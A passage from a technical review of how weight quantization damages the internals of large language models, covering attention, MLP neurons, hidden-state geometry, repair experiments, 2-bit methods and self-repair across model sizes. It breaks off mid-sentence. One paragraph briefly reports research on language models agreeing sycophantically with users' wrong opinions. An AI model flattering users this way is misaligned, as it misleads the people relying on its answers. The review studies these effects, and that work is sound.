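| CKA at matching layers | high | very low |
| Overlap of principal directions | over 0.8 | near 0 |
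| Alignment of the error with the signal | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

### Attention

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If a head can attend to n positions and gives position i the weight a_i, the normalized entropy is

E = − Σ a_i · log₂(a_i) / log₂(n)

It is 0 when all the attention goes to one position and 1 when every position gets the same share. A head can also concentrate on the wrong position, so the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the full-precision attention P and the quantized attention Q:

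JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

With base-2 logarithms, this runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no positions. An example with four positions shows why both measures are useful.

| Attention weights | Entropy | JSD from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 (original) | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
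| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.46 |

At 2 bits, both measures rose sharply. With AWQ instead of GPTQ, the entropy exceeded 0.80 in the middle-to-late layers. On GSM8K math problems, the 2-bit GPTQ model had high entropy from the first generated token. Its median solution was 151 tokens, about twice the original model's, because it tended to repeat itself or print meaningless numbers until it reached the length limit.

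These figures are hard to interpret because they average over all heads. Part of the low entropy in a healthy model comes from the many heads that attend mostly to the first few positions. If 2-bit rounding disrupted only this pattern, average entropy would rise even if the heads that retrieve facts still worked. Reporting the two measures for each head would show whether this is the case.

### Neurons in the MLP

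The entries of σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) are the MLP's neurons. In Llama, σ is the SiLU function, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. For example, 3 becomes 2.86 and −3 becomes −0.14. If a gate input (an entry of W_gate x) changes sign, the neuron can therefore switch on or off. The sign flip rate is the share of gate inputs whose sign differs between the quantized and full-precision models.

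The rate counts every flip equally, although many are harmless. A gate input that moves from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the SiLU output only from about 0.05 to −0.05. The meaning of "over 30%" also depends on how many gate inputs are normally negative. If half are, unrelated signs would differ in 50% of places. If 80% are negative in both models, unrelated signs would differ in only 32%, so a rate just over 30% would mean that almost none of the original pattern remained.

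With 2-bit AWQ, nearly 80% of gate inputs in the middle layers changed sign. Randomly scrambling evenly balanced signs would change only 50% of them. A large offset shared by many gate inputs could cause so many sign changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the same neurons respond most strongly in each model by taking the top 1% from each and computing the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so each set holds about 143. An index of 0.1 means the sets share about 26. Two random sets would share one or two, so the 2-bit model still strongly activates some of the same neurons as the 16-bit model. But these may be neurons that respond strongly to every text. Comparing the 16-bit model's top neurons on two unrelated questions would give a better baseline than chance.

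The last MLP measure is the cosine similarity between the two models' MLP outputs. At 4 bits it is about 0.8, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model retrieves the right concept imprecisely. But if two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.8, their difference is 63% as long as either one, a signal-to-noise ratio of only 4 decibels. The 4-bit model's MLP outputs are therefore already very noisy on the questions it fails. At 2 bits, the cosine drops almost to zero in the first layers, so the output's direction is unrelated to the original's.

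### The arrangement of the hidden states

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange a whole set of texts. Let X hold the full-precision hidden states with one row per text, and let Y hold the quantized ones, both shifted so that each column averages zero. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which applies the measure to 14 different models, gives the linear version as

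CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of hidden states differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and close to 0 if they vary in unrelated ways. Suppose quantization rotated every hidden state in the same way, so that each ended up at right angles to the original. The cosine similarity would be 0 but CKA would still be 1. A low CKA at 2 bits therefore rules out a simple rotation as the cause of the low cosine similarity. The hidden states of the 2-bit model kept a little of the original structure, which the team attributes to the residual connections. The separate outputs of its attention blocks and MLPs kept almost none.

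A high CKA is weaker evidence that a model still works. CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated, but the later layers have fixed weights and cannot undo the rotation. A model could therefore have perfect CKA at one layer and still fail.

The team also compared the main directions along which the hidden states vary. They took the 50 directions with the most energy in each model, which held over 90% of the total, and measured the overlap as

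overlap = (1/k) · Σ σ_i²

where k is 50 and the σ_i are the singular values of V_fᵀV_q, a matrix of dot products between the two sets of directions. With one direction per model, the overlap would be the squared cosine of the angle between them. Two random sets of 50 directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.012. The 4-bit model stayed above 0.8 and the 2-bit model was near zero, which agrees with the CKA result.

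The overlap between the error and the signal is less informative than it looks. The team subtracted the full-precision hidden states from the quantized ones, took the 50 main directions of the difference, and measured how much they overlap with the main directions of the full-precision states. They conclude that the 2-bit error, with an overlap of about 0.8, interferes directly with the model's main features, and that the 4-bit error, with an overlap of about 0.3, resembles random noise.

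An overlap of 0.3 is about 25 times the random value, so the 4-bit error is far from random. The 2-bit value would be high for almost any model that lost its signal. For example, if a hidden state of (10, 0) becomes (0, 3), the error is (−10, 3), and 92% of its energy lies along the original direction because the original value is gone. The alignment would stay low only if the model added something much larger than the signal it lost. The figure of 0.8 therefore adds little to the evidence from the near-zero overlap of principal directions.

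### Clean inputs for 2-bit layers

A component with good weights could look broken on all these measures just because its input is already damaged. To test the components themselves, Zhou and colleagues gave the 2-bit model clean values.

Patching in the full-precision hidden state at the last token of the subject restored many answers in the 4-bit model. In the 2-bit model, it had almost no effect at any layer. This is consistent with the later layers being unable to use a correct input, but the patch corrects only one position, and the other positions still supply noisy keys and values.

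The zeroing test adds little evidence at 2 bits. It showed no clear pattern, which the paper interprets as a loss of the normal dependencies. But the right answer's probability is already near zero, so zeroing could not lower it much.

A third experiment is more convincing because every position receives a nearly clean input. The team kept the first several layers at 8 or 4 bits and rounded the rest to 2. The cosine similarity with the 16-bit hidden state stayed above 0.9 through the protected layers, then collapsed as soon as the 2-bit layers began. Errors inherited from earlier layers cannot explain this drop. Layers that contribute nothing cannot explain it either, because the residual stream would carry the clean signal forward unchanged. The added updates must be at least about as long as the hidden state vector to turn it nearly at right angles to its old direction, so the 2-bit layers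 must be writing large wrong values into the stream.

The team also rounded layers 0 to k to 2 bits, left all later layers in 16 bits, and tested the resulting model on the robust subset (examples the 4-bit model got right) and the failure subset (examples it got wrong).

| 2-bit layers | Robust subset | Failure subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 65.47% | 15.03% |
| 0 and 1 | 41.65% | 5.29% |
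| 0 to 2 | 24.66% | 2.50% |
| 0 to 3 | 10.72% | 1.04% |
| 0 to 5 | 2.51% | 0.38% |

When two of the 32 layers have 2-bit weights and the other 30 are exact, the model loses more than half of the facts that survive when the whole model has 4-bit weights. The paper calls this damage instantaneous and irreversible. "Irreversible" is fair for the lost answers, since the 30 exact layers failed to recover them, but "instantaneous" is too strong. With only layer 0 at 2 bits, the model still answers about two-thirds of the robust questions, so that layer's output must still contain much of what the later layers need. Quantizing each of the next three layers removes between 36% and 57% of the remaining correct answers. This looks like error accumulating very rapidly rather than a single break.

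Rounding one type of matrix at a time supports the same conclusion. On Llama's failure subset, accuracy was 48.9% with only the query and key projections at 2 bits, 41.5% with only the output projections, and 21.1% with only the value projections. It was below 5% with only the gate and up projections or only the down projections. The paper concludes that no component remains robust at 2 bits. However, rounding the query and key projections to 2 bits lowered accuracy about as much as rounding the down projections to 4 bits, which left it at 49.6%. The number of bits alone therefore does not determine whether a component works.

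### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If 4-bit models fail only because of noise, strengthening the signal should restore their answers. Zhou and colleagues tried this in two steps. They first gave the most sensitive layers or weights extra precision. They then chose the layer whose decoded prediction was most confident, as measured by lowest entropy, and multiplied its logits by a factor α greater than 1 to keep the last layers from replacing the correct answer as the top prediction.

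Multiplying one layer's logits does not change their order, so the amplified logits must somehow be combined with those from later layers. Suppose the most confident layer gives the right answer a logit of 4 and a common word a logit of 2, while the final layer gives them 5 and 6. Adding twice the earlier logits to the final ones gives 13 and 10, which ranks the right answer above the common word.

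The table gives accuracy on each model's failure subset, where the unrepaired 4-bit copy scores 0%. The last two columns, calculated from the final accuracy, show how many questions the repair fixes and what share of the robust subset it could break before doing more harm than good.

| Model | Protection only | With amplification | α | Answers recovered | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
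| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% | 3 | 1,591 | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% | 9 | 412 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% | 7 | 397 | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% | 2 | 496 | 9% |

The paper does not explain how the team chose α. The four values are so different that a separate search for each model seems likely, and the paper reports the repair's accuracy only on the failure subset. With a single number to tune and hundreds of questions, ordinary overfitting would probably be small. A more serious problem is that overruling the last layers cannot lower accuracy on questions the model already got wrong, so a search on those questions would favor a large α however much it lowered accuracy on others.

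That damage could be considerable, because the last layers sometimes correct a wrong answer that the middle layers favor, as Deng found in unquantized models. Amplifying the middle layers by a factor of 7 or 9 could undo such corrections. In Gemma, the repair would lower the total number of correct answers across the two subsets if it spoiled more than 9% of the correct answers in the robust subset. The paper doesn't report the repaired models' accuracy on that subset, so its results do not show whether the repair improves a model overall. Applying the same amplification to the 16-bit model would show whether it reverses quantization damage or just helps with factual questions in general.

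The recovery is still evidence that the right answer remains available inside many failing 4-bit models. Protecting a few layers or weights restored between a third and two-thirds of the answers without any amplification. Near-ties account for some of the gain, but the recovery would be hard to explain if the other components had stopped working.

At 2 bits, neither the same protection nor EoRA restored the correct answers. EoRA adds a small correction to each rounded matrix, the product of two thin matrices. The paper gives no accuracies for these attempts, but it treats their failure as proof that the components malfunction and that only something like fine-tuning could rebuild them.

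A much larger amount of the same noise would have the same result. Protecting two of Llama's 32 layers leaves 30 at 2 bits, and six 2-bit layers are enough to remove almost every correct answer. The contrast between the 4-bit and 2-bit repairs therefore doesn't show whether the damage differs in kind or only in degree. Increasing the protection step by step would be more informative. If the problem is noise, accuracy should return gradually, but if the computation is broken, accuracy should stay near zero until the last broken component is replaced.

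### What neuron counts can miss

Quantization looks harmless on simpler measures, at least at moderate precision. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used bitsandbytes to quantize Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models to 8 and 4 bits. They examined MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers and found no drastic change that would discourage the use of quantized models.

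One of their measures counts dead neurons, whose activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on every input in a dataset. They expected rounding to create more of them, but the count barely changed. In the first layer of Phi-2, the share was 21.51% at 16 bits, 21.52% at 8 bits and 21.46% at 4 bits. The activation function in OPT-6.7B outputs exact zeros, so a dead neuron there is one that is always zero. The shares for that model were 23.35%, 23.45% and 23.43%, respectively.

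Two models can have the same number of dead neurons even if different neurons are dead or the live ones respond to different inputs. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, at most 0.05% of the neurons were dead at any precision, so there were almost none to count. The count could also miss a collapse, because a neuron with even one activation outside the range is not counted as dead, and a model that produces large wrong activations would therefore have few dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad did not test 3 or 2 bits, where they could have checked the measure against a model known to be broken. The Jaccard index suits this purpose better because it compares the identities of the neurons.

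Calibration can also miss a loss of accuracy, because it measures only how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence is as well calibrated as one that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence. Singh and Sajjad found mostly small changes in calibration, with no consistent direction. But in their data, when Llama-2-7B classified toxic comments at 4 bits, its accuracy fell by 14% and its average confidence by 13%. The two drops largely cancel in a calibration score, even though the model became much worse at the task.

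Their count of salient neurons changed more. For each prediction, they estimated how much every neuron contributed and counted those that scored above 80% of the highest score. In the first layer of Mistral-7B, the count fell from 513 at 16 bits to 444 at 8 bits and 142 at 4 bits. However, the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring neuron, so a change in that neuron alone can lower the count. If three neurons score 10, 9 and 8.5, the threshold is 8 and all three count as salient. If the first score rises to 12, the threshold rises to 9.6 and the other two neurons no longer count, even though their scores are the same.

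Hidden states change systematically even at 8 bits. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers to identify whether a hidden state came from a 16-bit model, its 8-bit GPTQ copy or its 4-bit GPTQ copy. Accuracy was at chance (33.3%) at the unquantized embedding layer and nearly 100% after the first quantized layer. Classifiers that used only the direction of the hidden state did equally well, while those that used only its length reached about 60% at best. A stable neuron count is therefore not evidence that hidden states are unchanged. But the result does not show that 8-bit rounding does harm, because a classifier can detect a tiny difference if it is consistent.

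### Two bits, or GPTQ at two bits

The collapse paper notes that the two failure modes are not strictly tied to particular numbers of bits. It also reports that the collapse occurs with AWQ as well as GPTQ. But both methods round each weight separately, so at 2 bits each weight can take only four values within its group. Newer methods use the same number of bits differently.

Vector quantization rounds many weights together. At 2 bits per weight, a group of 24 weights has 48 bits, enough to select one of about 280 trillion points in 24-dimensional space. *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026) arranges these points in an especially dense pattern called the Leech lattice. On normally distributed random numbers, the squared error at 2 bits was 15% of the variance with a uniform grid and 7.8% with the lattice. No method can get below 6.25%. QTIP, another method,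 encodes weights as a path through a large set of states, so each weight's value depends on its own bits and those of its neighbors.

The paper compared these methods in one program without any fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The GPTQ version first rotates the weights to spread out unusually large values, which makes it stronger than ordinary GPTQ.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
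|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65.5% | 74.9% |
| 2 bits, GPTQ with rotation | 25.2% | 29.9% |
| 2 bits, QTIP | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 2 bits, Leech lattice (best version) | 52.6% | 69.3% |

GPTQ reduces Llama to guessing, while the lattice preserves 68% of Llama's above-chance score and 89% of Qwen's. Two bits per weight are therefore enough to preserve most of what these models can do on this test. Rotated weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the lattice should have about half the error energy of a uniform grid. This modest reduction makes the difference between a useless model and a useful one, which suggests that as error gradually increases, performance falls sharply past a threshold.

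In an even closer comparison, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026, *CurveTQ*) encoded Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method related to QTIP, always at 2.29 bits per weight, and changed only how the software searched for the rounded values. A search that treated all rounding errors as equally bad left the model at chance on MMLU and below 3% on GSM8K. The model worked again when they either rotated the weights first or penalized errors more if they had a larger effect on the layer's output, and the two remedies gave average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. The same model in the same storage format can therefore fail or keep working, depending on which errors the search allows.

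Their results also cover the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the collapse experiments. Its average score was 63.2% at 16 bits, 49.8% with QTIP at 2 bits and 54.0% with CurveTQ at 2.29 bits. Those are large losses, but the models still work. With GPTQ at 2.25 bits, the model had a perplexity of 530 and produced no valid answers.

General claims about 2-bit quantization therefore need to specify the method. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights kept 2.2% to 8.4% of their above-chance performance at 2 bits with GPTQ, the only method they tested at that precision. Qwen3-8B kept 2.2%, compared with 89% on MMLU for the Leech lattice. The benchmarks differ, but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

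The papers on stronger 2-bit methods report perplexity and benchmark scores, but not gate flips or overlaps between neurons. Measuring these in a 2-bit QTIP copy of Llama-3.1-8B would directly test the distinction between the two failure modes. If it holds, the copy should resemble a 4-bit GPTQ model in that most of its gate signs are correct and it responds to clean activations. Testing copies of intermediate quality would be just as useful, because it would show whether these measures change gradually or abruptly.

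Retraining results give some support for a break between 3 and 2 bits. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models while quantizing them and measured how far the weights moved. At 3 and 4 bits, the weights changed by 10% to 20%, and the models came close to full-precision accuracy after about 10 billion tokens of training. At 2 bits and below, the weights changed by about 40%, and training took about 30 billion tokens to level off. Liu and colleagues call the smaller changes compensation and the larger ones reconstruction, which is also the collapse paper's word for what a 2-bit model needs.

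*Few Bits, One Law* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model has a perplexity of 7.73 at full precision, about 7,300 with 2-bit weights from GPTQ, and 9.29 after retraining at 2 bits with ParetoQ. But larger weight changes during retraining do not prove that the original computation was gone, because the steps of a 2-bit grid are wider and a weight must move farther to reach the next level. The starting point also matters. *LC-QAT* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from a 2-bit model made with vector quantization and outperformed earlier retraining methods with 0.1% to 10% of their training data. Much of the "reconstruction" at 2 bits may therefore be a result of starting from a badly rounded model.

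## How the rest of the network compensates, and how that depends on size

A quantized model can give almost the same output as the original even when some of its components contribute far less, because later components change what they add. Researchers call this self-repair. They first noticed it in unquantized models, where deleting an attention head often changed the output by less than the head's own contribution.

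*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose an early component adds 1 logit to the right answer, and a later component that reads its output subtracts 0.7. Deleting the early component also stops the subtraction, so the answer loses only 0.3 logits. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the deleted component contributed only 0.3 logits instead of 1.

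Self-repair is a recovery in the score of an answer, which can happen while the hidden state stays wrong. It differs from the error cancellation that Chen and colleagues measured, in which a layer's response to an error reduces the error in the hidden state. Even with that cancellation, the final hidden state after 4-bit rounding was off by about 24.5% of its length.

### A task with known components

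*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the damage to a component reaches the output, using a task for which earlier research had identified the main components involved. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the score m is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, the average score was between 3.95 and 5.05 logits, so a loss of half a logit is a roughly similar share of the score in each model.

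Two groups of attention heads have opposite effects on this score. Retrieval heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its logit, while copy-suppression heads attend to the same name and lower it.

Heads that lower the right answer on the name task help on ordinary text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such head in GPT-2 Small. It lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. On the name task, the right answer is a repeated word, so the head lowers its logit too.

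When the retrieval heads weaken, the suppression heads have less to suppress, so the answer regains some of its lead. McDougall and colleagues deleted the three main retrieval heads of GPT-2 Small and attributed 39% of the self-repair to two suppression heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contributed little to the answer before the deletion but supported it afterward.

### Accounting for the lost logits

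If the scale of the final norm stays fixed, each component's effect on the score is a simple dot product. Let c_i be the vector that component i adds to the residual stream at the last position. Its direct contribution is

a_i = (u_Mary − u_John) · c_i / s

where the u are the unembedding rows of the two names, with the final norm's learned weights folded in, and s is the scale that the final norm divides by in the undamaged model. The score is the sum of these contributions plus a remainder n:

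m = Σ a_i + n

Gupta and colleagues sorted the attention heads and MLPs into the damaged retrieval heads, the suppression heads and everything else. With Δ for the damaged value minus the undamaged one, they defined

- the deficit, D = −Σ Δa_i over the damaged heads
- the released suppression, R = Σ Δa_i over the suppression heads
- the backup response, B = Σ Δa_i over all other heads and MLPs
- the normalization change, N = Δn
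- the output harm, H = −Δm.

The change in the score is the sum of the changes in its parts, so Δm = −D + R + B + N. Reversing the sign gives

H = D − R − B − N

N arises mainly because damage can shorten the residual stream vector. The final normalization layer then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If the remaining contributions total 4 logits and the scale falls by 2%, the score rises by about 0.08 logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect alone compensates for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, although they treat the figure as rough.

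The identity holds by definition, so we cannot use it to explain why a component changed. B is also a net figure, so it can be near zero either because the other components barely changed or because large changes in them canceled out.

With the ten strongest retrieval heads deleted, the rest of GPT-2 XL made up 0.97 logits of the resulting deficit. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalization. With twenty or more heads deleted, the backup response was at least twice as large as the released suppression.

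### Ten quantized heads in a small model

Compensation also occurs when rounding weakens the heads without deleting them. Gupta and colleagues rounded the query, key, value and output weights of the ten strongest retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the score fell by only 0.54. The other 1.16 logits were made up elsewhere:

0.54 = 1.70 − (R + B + N), so R + B + N = 1.16

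The heads lost the equivalent of 39% of the model's original lead for "Mary", but the lead itself shrank by only 13%. An accuracy test would probably miss most of this damage, since "Mary" still has a comfortable lead on average.

The team deliberately calibrated the grid poorly, extending it three times as far on the side of the larger extreme. This doubles the step size when the largest positive and negative weights are about equal. All other weights kept full precision, including those of the components that compensated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that compensation can hide damage from rounding, but it does not measure how much damage compensation hides in an ordinary 4-bit copy.

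### Equal damage at different sizes

Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same deficit, 0.5 logits. They zeroed the outputs of more and more retrieval heads and interpolated between the settings on either side of that deficit. Deleting the same number of heads in every model would not be a fair comparison, because the ten strongest heads contribute 1.3 logits in some Pythia models and 3.7 in others.

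Pythia-410M lost about 0.5 logits of its lead for "Mary" and recovered about 0.55, so the lead ended about 0.05 logits higher than before. Pythia-12B did not recover about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits it lost. Released suppression accounts for much of the difference between the models. It offset about 73% of the loss in the small model and little more than 10% in the large one. Before the damage, the small model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2.

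The team then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts, with the interventions fixed beforehand and deficits near 0.8 logits. The table gives the results in logits. Its last column, calculated from the deficit and the harm, is the share of the deficit that the network compensated for.

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Backup | Normalization | Harm | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
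| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models compensated fully for the loss, and the three larger ones compensated for between a third and a half of it. The drop looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights than a steady decline. Released suppression was large only in the smallest model. At 1B and 1.4B it contributed almost nothing and other attention heads did nearly all of the compensation, so it cannot explain in general why small models compensate better. Each size has only one trained model, so the error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training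 runs, and a second Pythia-1B might behave differently.

The larger models still have heads that respond protectively. The team tested this by holding the main backup heads at their undamaged outputs, so that they could not respond. In Pythia-12B, this raised the harm from 0.581 to 0.878 logits, although the net response of all its remaining attention heads was only 0.071. Also holding the suppression heads fixed raised the harm to 1.018, more than the original deficit of 0.851, so some other components must have changed in ways that hurt the answer.

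Gupta and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they have not tested, that the response involves more heads in larger models and more of those heads' changes cancel. A single head supplied 90% of the positive response at 1B, compared with 34 heads at 12B.

### The overshoot in the middle layers

The difference in suppression may be explained by how the lead of "Mary" over "John" develops across layers, which Gupta and colleagues measured in the undamaged models with the logit lens. In the four smaller models, the average lead rose above its final value in the middle of the network and then fell. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output.

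The team calls the early excess an overshoot. It suggests that smaller models first promote the answer too strongly and then correct this through suppression, while larger models form the answer more precisely and need less correction. The researchers also examined saved training checkpoints of four Pythia models to see whether overshoot and suppression develop together. The two broadly rose and fell together, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not intervene in the training.

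The overshoot depends heavily on how it is measured. When the team compared "Mary" with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John", the lead peaked at the output in all six models. The lens also normalizes each layer separately, which can lower the measured lead even if later layers don't suppress it. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and a component of 6 in the direction that favors "Mary" over "John". If later layers add only vectors at right angles to that direction and the length grows to 12, the normalized component falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

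In the table above, the 1B and 1.4B models also overshoot, yet their suppression heads released almost nothing when the retrieval heads were damaged. The overshoot may explain the behavior of Pythia-410M, but it does not predict how the other small models compensate.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different task, using prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion. Measured with the logit lens, the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic prompts peaked at 73% of the depth in Gemma-2-2B and at 94% in Mistral-7B, then declined. In Llama-3.1-70B, it kept growing until the output. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

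Because of overshoot, a gap between the original and quantized models in the middle layers can close by the output when they are compared layer by layer. If the quantized model's curve has a lower peak than the original's but the same final value, its retrieval heads may be damaged and its suppression heads may be subtracting less. A matching final value is therefore not evidence that the middle layers were unharmed.

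### Rounding, pruning and a second model family

Gupta and colleagues repeated the size comparison with a better 4-bit grid, choosing each row's step size to minimize the error in the weights. In each model, they rounded enough retrieval heads to bring the deficit as close as possible to 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, it rose from 41% at 125 million weights to 98% at 6.7 billion.

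The trend holds for rounding in two families, but in Pythia it is weaker than for deletion. Pythia-410M recovered the whole deficit after deletion but less than half of it after this rounding, probably because a rounded head still writes to the residual stream. D measures only what the head loses in the direction that separates the two names, but rounding errors in other directions can also disrupt later layers. So compensation measured by deleting heads is a poor estimate of compensation for quantization.

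In the pruning test, the team set the outputs of half of all attention heads to zero. They searched up to 200,000 random selections of heads for the three that removed the most of the ten strongest retrieval heads. With these three selections, the rest of the network compensated less in larger models, but the amount stayed positive. With typical selections, compensation varied around zero with no steady trend. Pruning half the heads also removes many that could have compensated, so a weaker and less regular response is unsurprising.

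### Release or reaction

Self-repair may need no reaction to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components oppose an earlier signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, and that weakening the signal simply weakens the opposition. They write the effect of a later component r on the answer as

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes right from wrong, and −1 when it has the value from a matching prompt with the opposite answer. A component with a negative γ opposes the signal.

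They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the effects at two other strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. If the rule is general, partial damage from rounding should lead to partial compensation, which fits the results for quantized heads.

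Their argument also weakens comparisons that rely on setting outputs to zero, because doing so can change the signal by very different amounts in different models. If a component's activation is 5 on a "Mary" prompt and 3 on the matching "John" prompt, the neutral value is 4, and setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −4, far beyond a full reversal of the signal. If the two activations are 3 and −1, the neutral value is 1 and zero corresponds to λ = −0.5.

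Matching the deficits at 0.5 logits does not remove this problem, since two models can lose the same direct contribution at very different values of λ. The rounding test is better evidence that size matters in quantized models, because it leaves the heads active and the damage comes from rounding, as it does in quantization.

### Why larger models still tolerate quantization better

In most experiments that quantize whole models, larger models are hurt less, contrary to the subtitle of Gupta and colleagues' paper, which states that compression hurts more as language models scale. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues applied GPTQ to five Qwen3 models and tested them on nine benchmarks. The table shows how much of its above-chance score each model retained.

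| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

At 3 bits, the largest model retains a share of its performance nearly three times as large as the smallest model does. The gap is widest on knowledge questions, where the 0.6B model retains 15.5% and the 14B model 83.6%, and narrowest on commonsense questions, where they retain 55.3% and 93.7%. At 2 bits, larger models no longer have this advantage. Zhou and colleagues also cite 3-bit GPTQ results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models, in which average accuracy fell by 14.5 points for the 8B model and 2.0 points for the 70B model.

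Retention is less reliable for small models. If a model scores 30% on a four-option test, it is only 5 points above chance, and losing one point lowers its retention by 20%. But size helps at 3 bits in all three groups of benchmarks, so this is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

The two findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues hold the damage fixed, while Zhou and colleagues hold the number of bits fixed. Output harm is the deficit multiplied by the share that the network doesn't compensate for. This share can be bigger in larger models and the output harm still smaller, if the same rounding causes a smaller deficit in them. The table below uses measured shares for 4-bit rounding in Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B, but the deficits are invented.

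| | Deficit | Share reaching the output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1.0 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Large model, equal damage | 1.0 | 91% | 0.91 |
| Large model, equal bits | 0.3 | 91% | 0.27 |

With these shares, the large model does better than the small one if its deficit is less than about 60% of the small model's. In larger Qwen3 models, the errors in each layer tend to be smaller and to grow less across layers, so these models could plausibly have a smaller deficit at the same number of bits.

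The Pythia results partly suggest this. At 4 bits, rounding 40 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 170 in Pythia-2.8B never produced a deficit of 0.5 logits. Pythia-12B did reach a deficit close to 0.5, so the damage does not simply shrink with size in this family.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that compression can be nearly harmless in a small model but harmful in a large one when their retrieval heads are equally damaged, but not when both models are quantized to the same number of bits. The studies also used different models, tasks, and amounts of rounding. Zhou and colleagues quantized every layer, so they also damaged the components that might have compensated.

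One experiment could connect the two results by quantizing whole models of several sizes from one family to 8, 4 and 3 bits, then measuring D, R, B, N and H on the name task along with benchmark retention. Comparing models at the same bit width would show whether the deficit shrinks with size, and comparing runs with similar deficits would show whether the share that reaches the output still grows with size.

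When the whole model is quantized, rounding can weaken the suppression heads directly. In the identity, this damage would appear as released suppression, as if it were a response to the weaker retrieval heads. Repeating each run with the suppression and backup heads restored to 16 bits would help separate their own rounding errors from their response. If the deficit did not shrink with size, the better retention of large Qwen3 models would need a different explanation.

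## Whether findings on the full-precision model hold for the quantized one

Researchers usually study or audit a language model at 16 bits, but many users run a 4-bit copy. Researchers may test the model's answers, read information from its hidden states, or confirm that fine-tuning removed unwanted knowledge. Any of these findings can fail to hold for the 4-bit copy, even when another holds.

### Features in a sparse autoencoder

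A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

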